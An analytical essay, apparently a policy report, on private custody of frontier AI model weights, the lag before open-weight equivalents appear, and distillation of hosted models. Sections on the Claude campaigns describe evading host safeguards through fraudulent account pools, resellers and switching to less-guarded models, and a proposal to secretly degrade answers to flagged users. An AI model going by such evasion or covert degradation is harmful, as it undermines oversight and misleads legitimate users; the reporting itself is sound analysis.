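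The history of Anthropic's Mythos models is harder to interpret. In April 2026 the company gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, citing the model's skill at finding weaknesses in software. By June it was selling Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Goldman noted that the launch came just over a week after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares. A sceptic can infer that Anthropic treated such models as too dangerous to release only until it had a financial reason to sell them. Anthropic said new guardrails had made general release safe, and it could plausibly have built them in two months. The company was willing to forgo sales for a short period, but it did not wait for the wider world to finish its defences.

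Secrecy about research raises a similar problem. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent time inside Anthropic studying how much AI speeds up the company's own research. METR could share its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding that information could help prevent a reckless race, but it could also protect trade secrets, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material served each purpose. To its credit, Anthropic let METR disclose that it had made redactions.

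Anthropic had to discuss its commercial position more directly in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026. It warned that others had tried to copy or distil its models and might continue. In the summary given in *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), copying could make Anthropic's products less distinctive and let competitors offer cheaper ones. Copying could also reproduce the models' abilities without their safety controls and raise national security concerns. Anthropic described the weights as valuable targets for state-sponsored theft.

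Anthropic told investors about both the safety and the commercial interest in secrecy in the same passage. This is weaker evidence than critics might hope for, because companies list in their prospectuses any risk that could later give a shareholder grounds to sue. But it does rule out the claim that secrecy is purely a public service, because Anthropic would expect to lose money if rivals could freely copy its models, regardless of the effect on public safety.

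### Power over everyone else's tools

Even if the profits were modest and the motives sincere, critics would still object that custody lets a few private companies decide what everyone else may do with a general-purpose technology. Fable 5's hidden limits showed this on a small scale, because an undisclosed change to a hosted model could spoil months of research. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, wrote that concentrating these abilities slows science and is harmful on balance.

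Anthropic acknowledges a general version of the danger. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that AI deployed at scale could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries". Control of Anthropic is also concentrated. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can elect and remove a majority of the board. The trust is a check on the founders and investors, but the public does not elect its trustees.

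Custody can also let a host restrain people more powerful than itself. Nolan writes that Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated it a national security risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. If the department had downloaded the weights, it would not have needed anyone's agreement. Whether a company should have that veto over an elected government is a separate question, and even people who support this refusal may object to how the veto is used later.

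Open weights would spread this power only partly. A university that downloads a leading model can study and adapt it but still can't afford to train the next one. The effect on competition among users is probably larger. Hugging Face cites an estimate that open-source software cost a little over $4 billion to create and is worth $8.8 trillion to the people who use it, largely because each company can build on it instead of starting from scratch. No one knows whether AI models will follow the same pattern.

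Regulation could make the concentration worse. Buytaert warns that rules only the largest developers can satisfy may shield them from competition without making anyone safer. In July 2026, Anthropic's Amodei proposed controls on powerful chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The first two would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The third would bind Anthropic as well, though a company with a large testing staff would find it easier to comply than a small one.

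### What would tell the motives apart?

None of this rules out a safety benefit. A bank's vault protects both the bank's profits and its customers' savings. If Anthropic withdraws a dangerous model within the recall window, people are safer even if it kept the weights private for revenue. The host's motive matters mainly for predicting what it will do when safety and revenue conflict, and for deciding how far to trust its account of the danger.

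Most of what hosts do fits either a commercial or a safety motive, so it is weak evidence for either. A better test is to look for cases where a host interested only in money would act differently from one interested only in safety.

| Action | Would a host interested only in money do it? | Would a host interested only in safety do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep its best model's weights private | Yes | Yes, if it could use the time |
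| Keep them private after an equivalent is public | Yes, while the model still earns money or reveals trade secrets | Not to contain that ability |
| Ban customers from training any competing model on outputs | Yes | Only for unsafe competitors |
| Restrict others' frontier AI research but not its own | Yes | Only if it trusted itself much more than others |
| Block harmless requests to catch dangerous ones | Up to a point, to avoid scandal and lawsuits | Yes |
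| Refuse a large government customer over how it would use the model | Rarely | Yes, if it judged the use dangerous |
| Shelve a finished model after poor safety tests | Only if the faults would drive customers away | Yes |

The best evidence for a safety motive comes from measures that annoy paying customers. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic's head of product management admitted that it would block some benign requests. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined the company, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". Storing customers' data for 30 days has also hurt Anthropic commercially, and Mowshowitz lists it among the reasons for a difficult third quarter. But both measures also serve Anthropic's commercial interests. A cyberattack traced to Fable would have been very bad for a company about to sell shares, and stored data can help it catch people distilling its models as well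 as people building malware. Still, a host interested only in money would probably have aimed for fewer false alarms. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short in alignment tests is also evidence of a safety motive, though unreliable products also sell badly.

Old models are the most informative case, because once a public equivalent exists, keeping the original's weights private no longer limits access to the abilities the two share. OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's weights when BLOOM and OPT appeared in 2022, although Hugging Face counted them as comparable. OpenAI may have feared revealing how it trained its models, or seen little demand. It might also have had safety concerns about some difference between the models. But a developer that justifies custody only by the time it takes public models to catch up ought to be able to say when they have caught up, and what it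 will then release. It would lose little by publishing that commitment if the old model no longer had commercial value.

Limits on AI research and bans on training competitors also serve mostly commercial ends, because they apply regardless of how safe the competitor is. A host could exempt developers that pass an independent safety assessment, or hold its own internal use of the model to the limits it sets for others. Commercial motives alone would not easily explain either step.

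### How a lead is spent

Another reason defenders want careful developers to stay ahead is that a comfortable lead lets them take precautions without losing the race. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out this argument in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He expected more openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term. In the long term, he thought openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good, but that sharing source code, science and possibly capabilities could tighten the competition around the time advanced AI arrives. In a very close race, a developer that adopts a safety method that takes time or weakens its system may lose to one that doesn't.

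Published weights are closest to source code in this scheme because competitors can use them at once. Bostrom's argument therefore supports custody even if the host never recalls anything. But that support depends on how the host uses its lead. A developer six months ahead can spend four months testing and repairing its model and still finish first. If it spends all six training a stronger model, it keeps its lead but gains no time for safety, and custody funds the race that worried Bostrom.

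Anthropic's prospectus gives little reason to expect that custody will buy safety time. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company tells investors that slowing down has to happen across the industry and that it will not do so alone. Its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A developer can reasonably argue against slowing down alone, because a less careful rival may then take the lead. But every developer can make the same argument, and a lead provides no safety if whoever holds it cannot risk slowing down.

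The companies are at least discussing how to use a lead. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published his company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training teaches it to be an assistant. He suggested that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in his December 2026 article *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and wrote that, given the uncertainty about alignment, developers must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. He also found drawbacks in using loss as the limit. For one, loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which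 models learn much of their skill at science and programming, so a company could stay under the limit and still make its model considerably more capable.

Publishing the curve gave competitors information that Anthropic had kept to itself. Bostrom thought this kind of openness about capability might intensify a race. The purpose here is to make a joint slowdown verifiable, which seems worth some loss of secrecy. But neither company commits in its article to stopping at a particular point.

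Where a developer's computing power goes is one sign of how it uses its lead. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan modelled a developer that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and serving customers. In the model, safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the later risk of catastrophe. In his main scenario, shifting computing power from customers to safety, more heavily at the start, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance at full speed is 25%, it falls to 14%. The best rule he tested that also took computing power from capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point.

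These percentages depend on assumptions about how well safety research works, which nobody has measured, so the comparison between them is more useful than the figures themselves. In this model, a developer can reduce risk a good deal without delaying its next AI model if it is willing to give customers less in the meantime. That would lower revenue now, so the developer's choice would help distinguish a safety motive from a commercial one.

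Avi Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that slowing down would also hurt the United States less than people fear. He thinks its real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI computing power, rather than being a few months ahead in research, and he expects that advantage to matter more as AI systems do more of the work. He considers the possibility that China pools its computing power or that export controls fail. If he is right, American developers could give up much of their lead in time and still have the means to recover it. This is less reassuring for a single company, because its closest competitors are also American and buy the same chips.

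Anthropic has published some of the information needed to check how it uses its lead. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they allocate computing power. The company published a snapshot of its own figures and plans to let outside evaluators monitor them. It also expects the figures to shift if developers coordinate on slowing down, which implies that the current ones partly reflect competition. If later snapshots show a growing share of computing power going to safety while Anthropic is ahead, that would be evidence that it is using its lead for safety.

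## How soon an equivalent model appears outside anyone's control

The arguments for and against custody both depend on how soon an equivalent model appears outside anyone's control. Several groups have measured this lag since 2025, and most of their averages fall between three and ten months.

### Matching scores to dates

The usual way to measure the lag is to take an open-weight model's score on a test and find when a hosted model first reached it. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek published R1, which matched several of o1-preview's scores, on 20 January 2025, so the lag on those tests was a little over four months.

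This method can measure a lag only after an open-weight model has caught up, so a host releasing a model today can't use it to measure how long it will be before someone publishes an equivalent. The figures also leave out any leap that no open-weight model has yet matched, so the lag can look short just after the best hosted models have jumped ahead.

Researchers also have to decide how close counts as a match. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single index. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). A hosted model had therefore passed Kimi K2.6's score at least five months earlier. But the margin of error is several points, so Kimi K2.6 may have been as capable as Gemini 3 Pro, which would make the lag shorter.

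Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models lagged the best hosted models by an average of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best hosted model was not significantly better. To test significance, it recalculated the index from many random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted the open-weight model as having caught up if that model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples, which resolved statistical uncertainty in favour of open-weight models. The average lag rose to six months when Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright.

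The difference in scores supports the longer figure. Open-weight models were eight points behind on average. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a gain of eight points takes almost seven months.

An earlier estimate by Epoch AI, from October 2025, put the average lag since the start of 2023 at 3.5 months, though its 90% confidence interval ran from about one month to just over five. The lag varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, whereas Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best hosted model for some weeks in 2024. The small rise between the two estimates is weak evidence that the lag is growing, because the later estimate falls well within the earlier one's confidence interval and the method changed between them.

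An independent analysis of 17 benchmarks used a simpler method. It measured the time between a hosted model first reaching a given score, such as 50% of answers correct, and an open-weight model reaching the same score. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions are not freely available.

### Lags in hacking skills

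Government testing has concentrated on hacking. In July 2026 AISI reported that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as two hosted models released four months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. The comparison used 70 short tasks that test skills such as cryptography and finding weaknesses in websites.

AISI also has models attack simulated networks from start to finish. One attack has 32 steps across about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January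 to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) likewise found the model's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Epoch AI found a longer lag in hacking than in general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored as well on hacking as the best hosted models had six to seven months earlier, while Epoch AI put the lag in general ability at four months. Since these two capable evaluators disagree about which ability has the longer lag, the difference of two or three months may come from their choice of tests.

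AISI had seen few jumps in hacking skill as large as those made by two hosted models of spring 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The figures above do not cover what happened next, and AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot's new model, whose weights came out in November, matched Claude Mythos 5, a hosted model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. AISI concluded that the gap between hosted and open-weight models had "broadly held", while the hacking skill available to everyone had risen.

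| Measurement | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Independent analysis, 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| Independent analysis, 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 |
| AISI, 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
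| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | Almost 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| AISI, December 2026 | Long simulated attacks | About 5 |

### Why the figures differ

Tuning to public tests probably explains much of the difference between results on public and private benchmarks. Developers can train a model on public questions, or on very similar tasks, without improving it as much at other work. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this explanation. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

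The figures from private tests may overstate the lag, though. Some testers keep their questions secret by running open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose copies sometimes perform slightly worse than the original. Two of the private tests also had leaks that favoured hosted models. A lag of about six to eight months seems a fairer guess for a typical ability than either extreme, but nobody has measured it on ordinary work.

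How soon an equivalent model appears also depends on which ability researchers test. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 60 on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, one point below GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was much worse at exploitation, or turning a software flaw into a working attack. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that it scored 32.2% in a joint British and American assessment, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models. It failed to run code of its choice on the target in any of the 41 tasks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, while the best hosted models did so in 20 on average. Open-weight models trail by about seven months on a furniture-assembly test of seeing and reasoning about objects, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A host therefore has to estimate how long a recall would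 work against the particular harm it fears.

Every estimate measures the lag from a hosted model's release, but its developer may have finished it much earlier. The Interconnects newsletter article *GLM-5.3* suggests that Z.ai releases its models within days of finishing them, while OpenAI and Anthropic usually take months and very likely have much better models in-house. If so, American developers are further ahead in research than the lag suggests. The extra time helps defenders prepare only if developers use it to warn them.

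### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced the restricted release of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and that it let selected security partners try the model first.

GLM-5.3's weights became publicly available on 28 August, according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) and IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). That was 143 days after Mythos Preview was announced and 80 days after Anthropic put Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale. If GLM-5.3 really was an equivalent model, the 143 days are the better measure of how long defenders had, and the 80 days are the better measure of how long a recall from the general public could have worked.

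An equivalent model seems to have appeared already for finding software flaws. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and trigger known flaws, according to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*. Fable 5 scored 83.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol 83.6%. These scores are weak evidence that GLM-5.3 is the best, because all eight models in Z.ai's table scored between 77% and 85%. Fable 5's score may also be too low, because its safeguards could pass requests to an older model.

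The gap was much wider on exploitation. ExploitBench gives a model a known flaw in the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome, then scores how far the model gets towards taking control. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, against 78.0% for Fable 5 and 76.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitGym, another exploitation test, GLM-5.3 solved 130 of 869 tasks with six hours for each. The two leading hosted models solved 247 and 293.

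CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57.2% on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.3 appears to have come within several points of that score in under five months. The comparison is inexact, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's version of the test and 24.4% in Z.ai's. GLM-5.3 was still far behind the best hosted models of August because they had improved too. A wide gap in scores can therefore reflect a lag of only a few months when the best models are improving quickly.

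Z.ai also made this jump using the same base model for GLM-5.3 as for GLM-5.2, whose weights had been public since 16 June. It attributes every gain to post-training, in which a model practises tasks after its initial training on text. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench as GLM-5.2, released about two months earlier. Other well-equipped groups could in principle have trained the public weights further. A test of an open-weight model on its release day can therefore underestimate what people will soon be able to do with it.

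Attackers may not need the best model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 used security fixes that had not yet reached Firefox users to work out how to attack the flaws. It built working exploits for six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Withdrawing Fable 5 at that point would not have helped prevent this kind of attack, even though Fable 5 was much better at exploitation in general.

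Hardware keeps some people from using the new models. Cornelißen says GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes, far beyond an ordinary personal computer, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is about four times as large. Anyone with money can rent machines instead. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card match the best models within a year or less, so a recall might work against amateurs for some months after it stops working against organised criminals.

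### What could change the lag

American developers have far more computing power than their Chinese competitors, who publish most of the leading open-weight models. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. Yet open-weight models have stayed less than a year behind on nearly every measure. Interconnects attributes the short lag to Z.ai's skill at post-training, its quick releases and its greater attention to public benchmarks. It describes distillation as a minor cause, though others disagree.

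The US government has tried to widen the difference in computing power. For years, Chinese developers could avoid its export controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to chips in overseas data centres entirely.

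Slower releases would lengthen the lag, but by less than this suggests. Suppose a new open-weight model is g months behind the best hosted models on the day its weights appear, and such models appear every T months. A hosted model released at a random moment then waits g months, plus half the interval between open releases on average:

average lag = g + T ÷ 2

Moonshot and Z.ai both release open models. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August, with Moonshot's Kimi K3 between them and Kimi K3.1 Pro following in November. If a new leader appears about every two months and starts four months behind, the average lag is five months, and halving every developer's pace raises it only to six. If Moonshot were the only open developer, with the same starting gap, moving from a release every six months to one every 12 would raise the average lag from seven months to ten. Chip controls would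 have a larger effect if they also made each new model weaker, which would widen the starting gap. It is too soon to tell whether they will, since the rule is only weeks old and the government can still grant licences.

The lag also depends on developers continuing to publish model weights, which not all of them do for every model. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API, although Alibaba has published many other Qwen models. According to IT之家, Z.ai's new licence for GLM-5.3 requires companies with annual revenue above $10 billion to pass a security review before they offer the model as a service. This requirement could restrain large cloud companies but won't deter criminals.

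Moonshot tried to publish a strong model with weaker hacking skills. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed hacking data before releasing the weights. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it launched the hosted version on 23 October and promised the weights for 4 November. AISI still found the model comparable to Mythos 5. Removing the data may have made the model less dangerous, but it did not keep this level of hacking skill out of public hands.

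An ability stays contained only if every developer that could publish a model with it holds back. If five developers could each publish an equivalent, and each independently had a 70% chance of holding back, the chance that all five would do so is only about 17%. These numbers are invented, and real developers' decisions are not independent, because they watch each other and answer to governments. A Chinese ban on publishing the most capable models could delay an open equivalent far more than a few months of slower training would, because nearly all the leading open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese.

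### When a rival hosts the equivalent

A rival's hosted model can make recalling a model less effective long before anyone publishes comparable weights. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In CAISI's tests, with both companies' system-level safeguards switched off, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% on a set of hacking puzzles and Mythos Preview scored 65.6%. Mythos Preview was clearly better at exploitation, scoring 57.2% to GPT-5.5's 40.7%.

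By October such overlaps were common among the most capable hosted models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's general index, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place. If Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5.1, most of its customers could have found a substitute the same day. So could someone misusing it, if they got past Google's safeguards.

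An equivalent model hosted by a rival company is still under someone's control, because the rival can restrict or withdraw it. But restricting or withdrawing both models would require the rival's agreement or a government order that covers both companies. The rival would have a commercial reason to refuse, because customers who had just lost one model would be looking for another.

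## Whether rivals can copy or steal a hosted model

A developer trying to match a hosted model can train its own model on the hosted model's answers, work out independently how the hosted model was built, or steal its weights. American officials have spent much of 2026 accusing Chinese companies of training on hosted models' answers. Theft of weights has had less attention, although it would do more damage to custody.

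### How distillation works

Distillation, as a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean used the term, means training a small "student" model to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to each possible next word. The student then learns from the likely alternatives as well as the word the teacher produced. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, outsiders can't copy a hosted model this way because an API doesn't expose the information they need, so they train on the teacher's text instead.

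The developer first collects prompts. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who also writes Interconnects, says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that this is often the hardest part. He puts the usual number of prompts at around a million. The most useful ones come with a working environment, such as faulty software and tests that show whether a repair worked.

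Next, the developer sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers, ideally with the teacher's working before each one. The working shows the method as well as the result, which makes it valuable, so hosts usually hide it or show only a summary. The developer then discards poor answers and trains the student to predict the remaining answers word by word, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The student learns the teacher's habits as well as its methods, which is why some Chinese models give their name as Claude.

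Reinforcement learning follows fine-tuning. The student model attempts tasks, an automatic check grades each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to the successes. Lambert describes the fine-tuning as only the start of a long and strenuous process.

A developer can't simply pick the strongest teacher model either. Researchers have repeatedly found that training on a smaller model's answers works better, and that training on some teachers' answers makes the student model worse.

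### The campaigns against Claude

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and its answer. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes far more of these exchanges to some of the developers than to others.

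| Developer | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming as an autonomous agent, use of software tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, programming, data analysis, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies to politically sensitive questions |

The developers reached Claude mainly through services that resell access. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Individual requests usually looked harmless, but Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by their volume, their repetition and signs that many accounts were acting together.

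Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A rival can therefore begin copying a hosted model about as soon as its developer puts it on sale.

Anthropic is both the accuser and the injured party, and it used the announcement to argue for export controls it already supported. But other companies have reported similar activity. According to TechInformed, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of free-riding on American models the same month, and Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning.

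Banning the accounts did not end the copying. In September 2026 Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool. DeepSeek made over 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July, about 80 times its total as of February. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, which a developer can do without sending the host any requests.

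Demand for resold access goes well beyond AI developers. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* describes a congressional investigation that found vendors openly selling accounts on the Chinese shopping site Taobao, with top listings showing 50,000 transactions. To stop distillation, a host has to pick out a few developers from all these customers.

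Hosts can respond by looking for accounts that behave alike, training classifiers to recognise extraction, asking customers they suspect to prove their identity, and sharing what they learn with other hosts. But each check makes the product harder to use. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee in April that AI companies face a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping their products easy to access. According to Interconnects, fully restricting distillation is almost impossible while the best models are available through APIs, and no leading developer will risk giving up those APIs.

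Three US security agencies recommended in September that hosts subtly worsen their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The proposal revives the argument about Fable 5's hidden limits. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that ordinary customers who were wrongly flagged would get worse answers with no way to know. The agencies did want hosts to inform legitimate safety researchers, but a host would first have to identify them correctly.

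Keeping a model from the general public seems to work better. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only approved organisations could use. Safeguards on a public model can help too. Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu, tried to extract Fable 5's hacking skills before it released GLM-5.3. According to Anthropic, Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, so Z.ai switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's top model. Z.ai's employees thought those models had weaker safeguards.

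GLM-5.3 then scored about as well as Fable 5 at finding software flaws. Nobody has shown how much of that skill came from distillation, and only Anthropic has given an account of the campaign. If that account is accurate, one host's caution led Z.ai to copy a different model but did not keep it from acquiring the skill.

### How much copying answers helps

Distillation matters to custody only if it lets a rival build an equivalent model sooner. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether distillation could save MiniMax and Zhipu enough computing to make up the difference with Anthropic, which spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the two combined.

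Some of the best evidence comes from DeepSeek, which distilled its own R1 model into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The table gives each model's number of active parameters, which are the weights it uses to produce each word. AIME and MATH test competition mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
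| Student, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, medium | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, small | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model kept most of R1's score on MATH but little of its science skill on GPQA, a four-option test on which guessing would score 25%. Epoch AI found that distillation saved several times the initial training compute on GPQA and hundreds of times or more on MATH. A developer that wants one narrow ability can evidently get it with relatively little compute, which makes hosting less effective at keeping such an ability from rivals.

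Distillation saves less compute when the goal is broad ability. Epoch AI cites Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute, which beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as much text. Distillation was only part of Olmo 3's training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold but probably doesn't close a tenfold gap. A fourfold saving, for example, would shrink a tenfold compute gap to 2.5-fold.

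The R1 results may also overstate what rivals can achieve against a hosted model. DeepSeek had all of its own model's reasoning to work with, whereas Alibaba had to extract Claude's reasoning while Anthropic tried to hide it. But the quantity of text isn't much of an obstacle. About four billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, were enough to distil R1. Interconnects estimated that the February campaigns by MiniMax and Moonshot had yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange. At the same length, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion.

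Lambert argues that distillation is becoming less important. Later in training, models used to improve mostly by fine-tuning on good answers, which another model can supply. They now improve much more through reinforcement learning, where a model has to learn from its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing power at this stage, and another model's attempts can't replace them. He adds that if copied answers were enough, any developer could catch up with GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 by training on their outputs, but none has.

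This is a good argument that distillation doesn't fully explain Chinese progress, but a weaker one that hosted models contribute little. Anthropic reports that Zhipu used Claude to write training tasks, solutions and tests, and that Alibaba used it to build environments for reinforcement learning. That is closer to using Claude as an engineer than to distilling it, and it helps with the stage that Lambert says distillation can't replace. Lambert doubts that using a hosted model to grade answers achieves much, partly because doing so on a large scale with the strongest models would cost too much.

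He also makes an exception for new subjects. When American models are far ahead in some field, such as the research-level physics in the CritPt benchmark, a first set of answers from one of them can get a rival started. One hosted model may well be far ahead in dangerous abilities when they first appear. Anthropic says its own experiments also suggest that a distilled model can help people do dangerous things in biology or hacking even when the copied answers contain little about either subject. This is well worth testing, and outside researchers could do so with an open-weight teacher.

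In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI took a much stronger view, calling distillation the core of six Chinese companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". They also asserted that it significantly shortens the time it takes to develop a leading model. The volume of traffic shows that the companies badly wanted Claude's answers, but not how much longer their models would have taken without them.

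SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarizes the agencies as saying that DeepSeek distilled models including Claude 3.7, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 to train its R1 and V3. But DeepSeek published the original R1 in January 2025, before any of those three models came out. They could have contributed only to later versions, so they don't explain how DeepSeek first caught up with OpenAI's reasoning models.

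### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, 37 days after Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. He said Moonshot had an internal platform for switching quickly between access routes to avoid detection. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* notes that he didn't explain how the government got this information.

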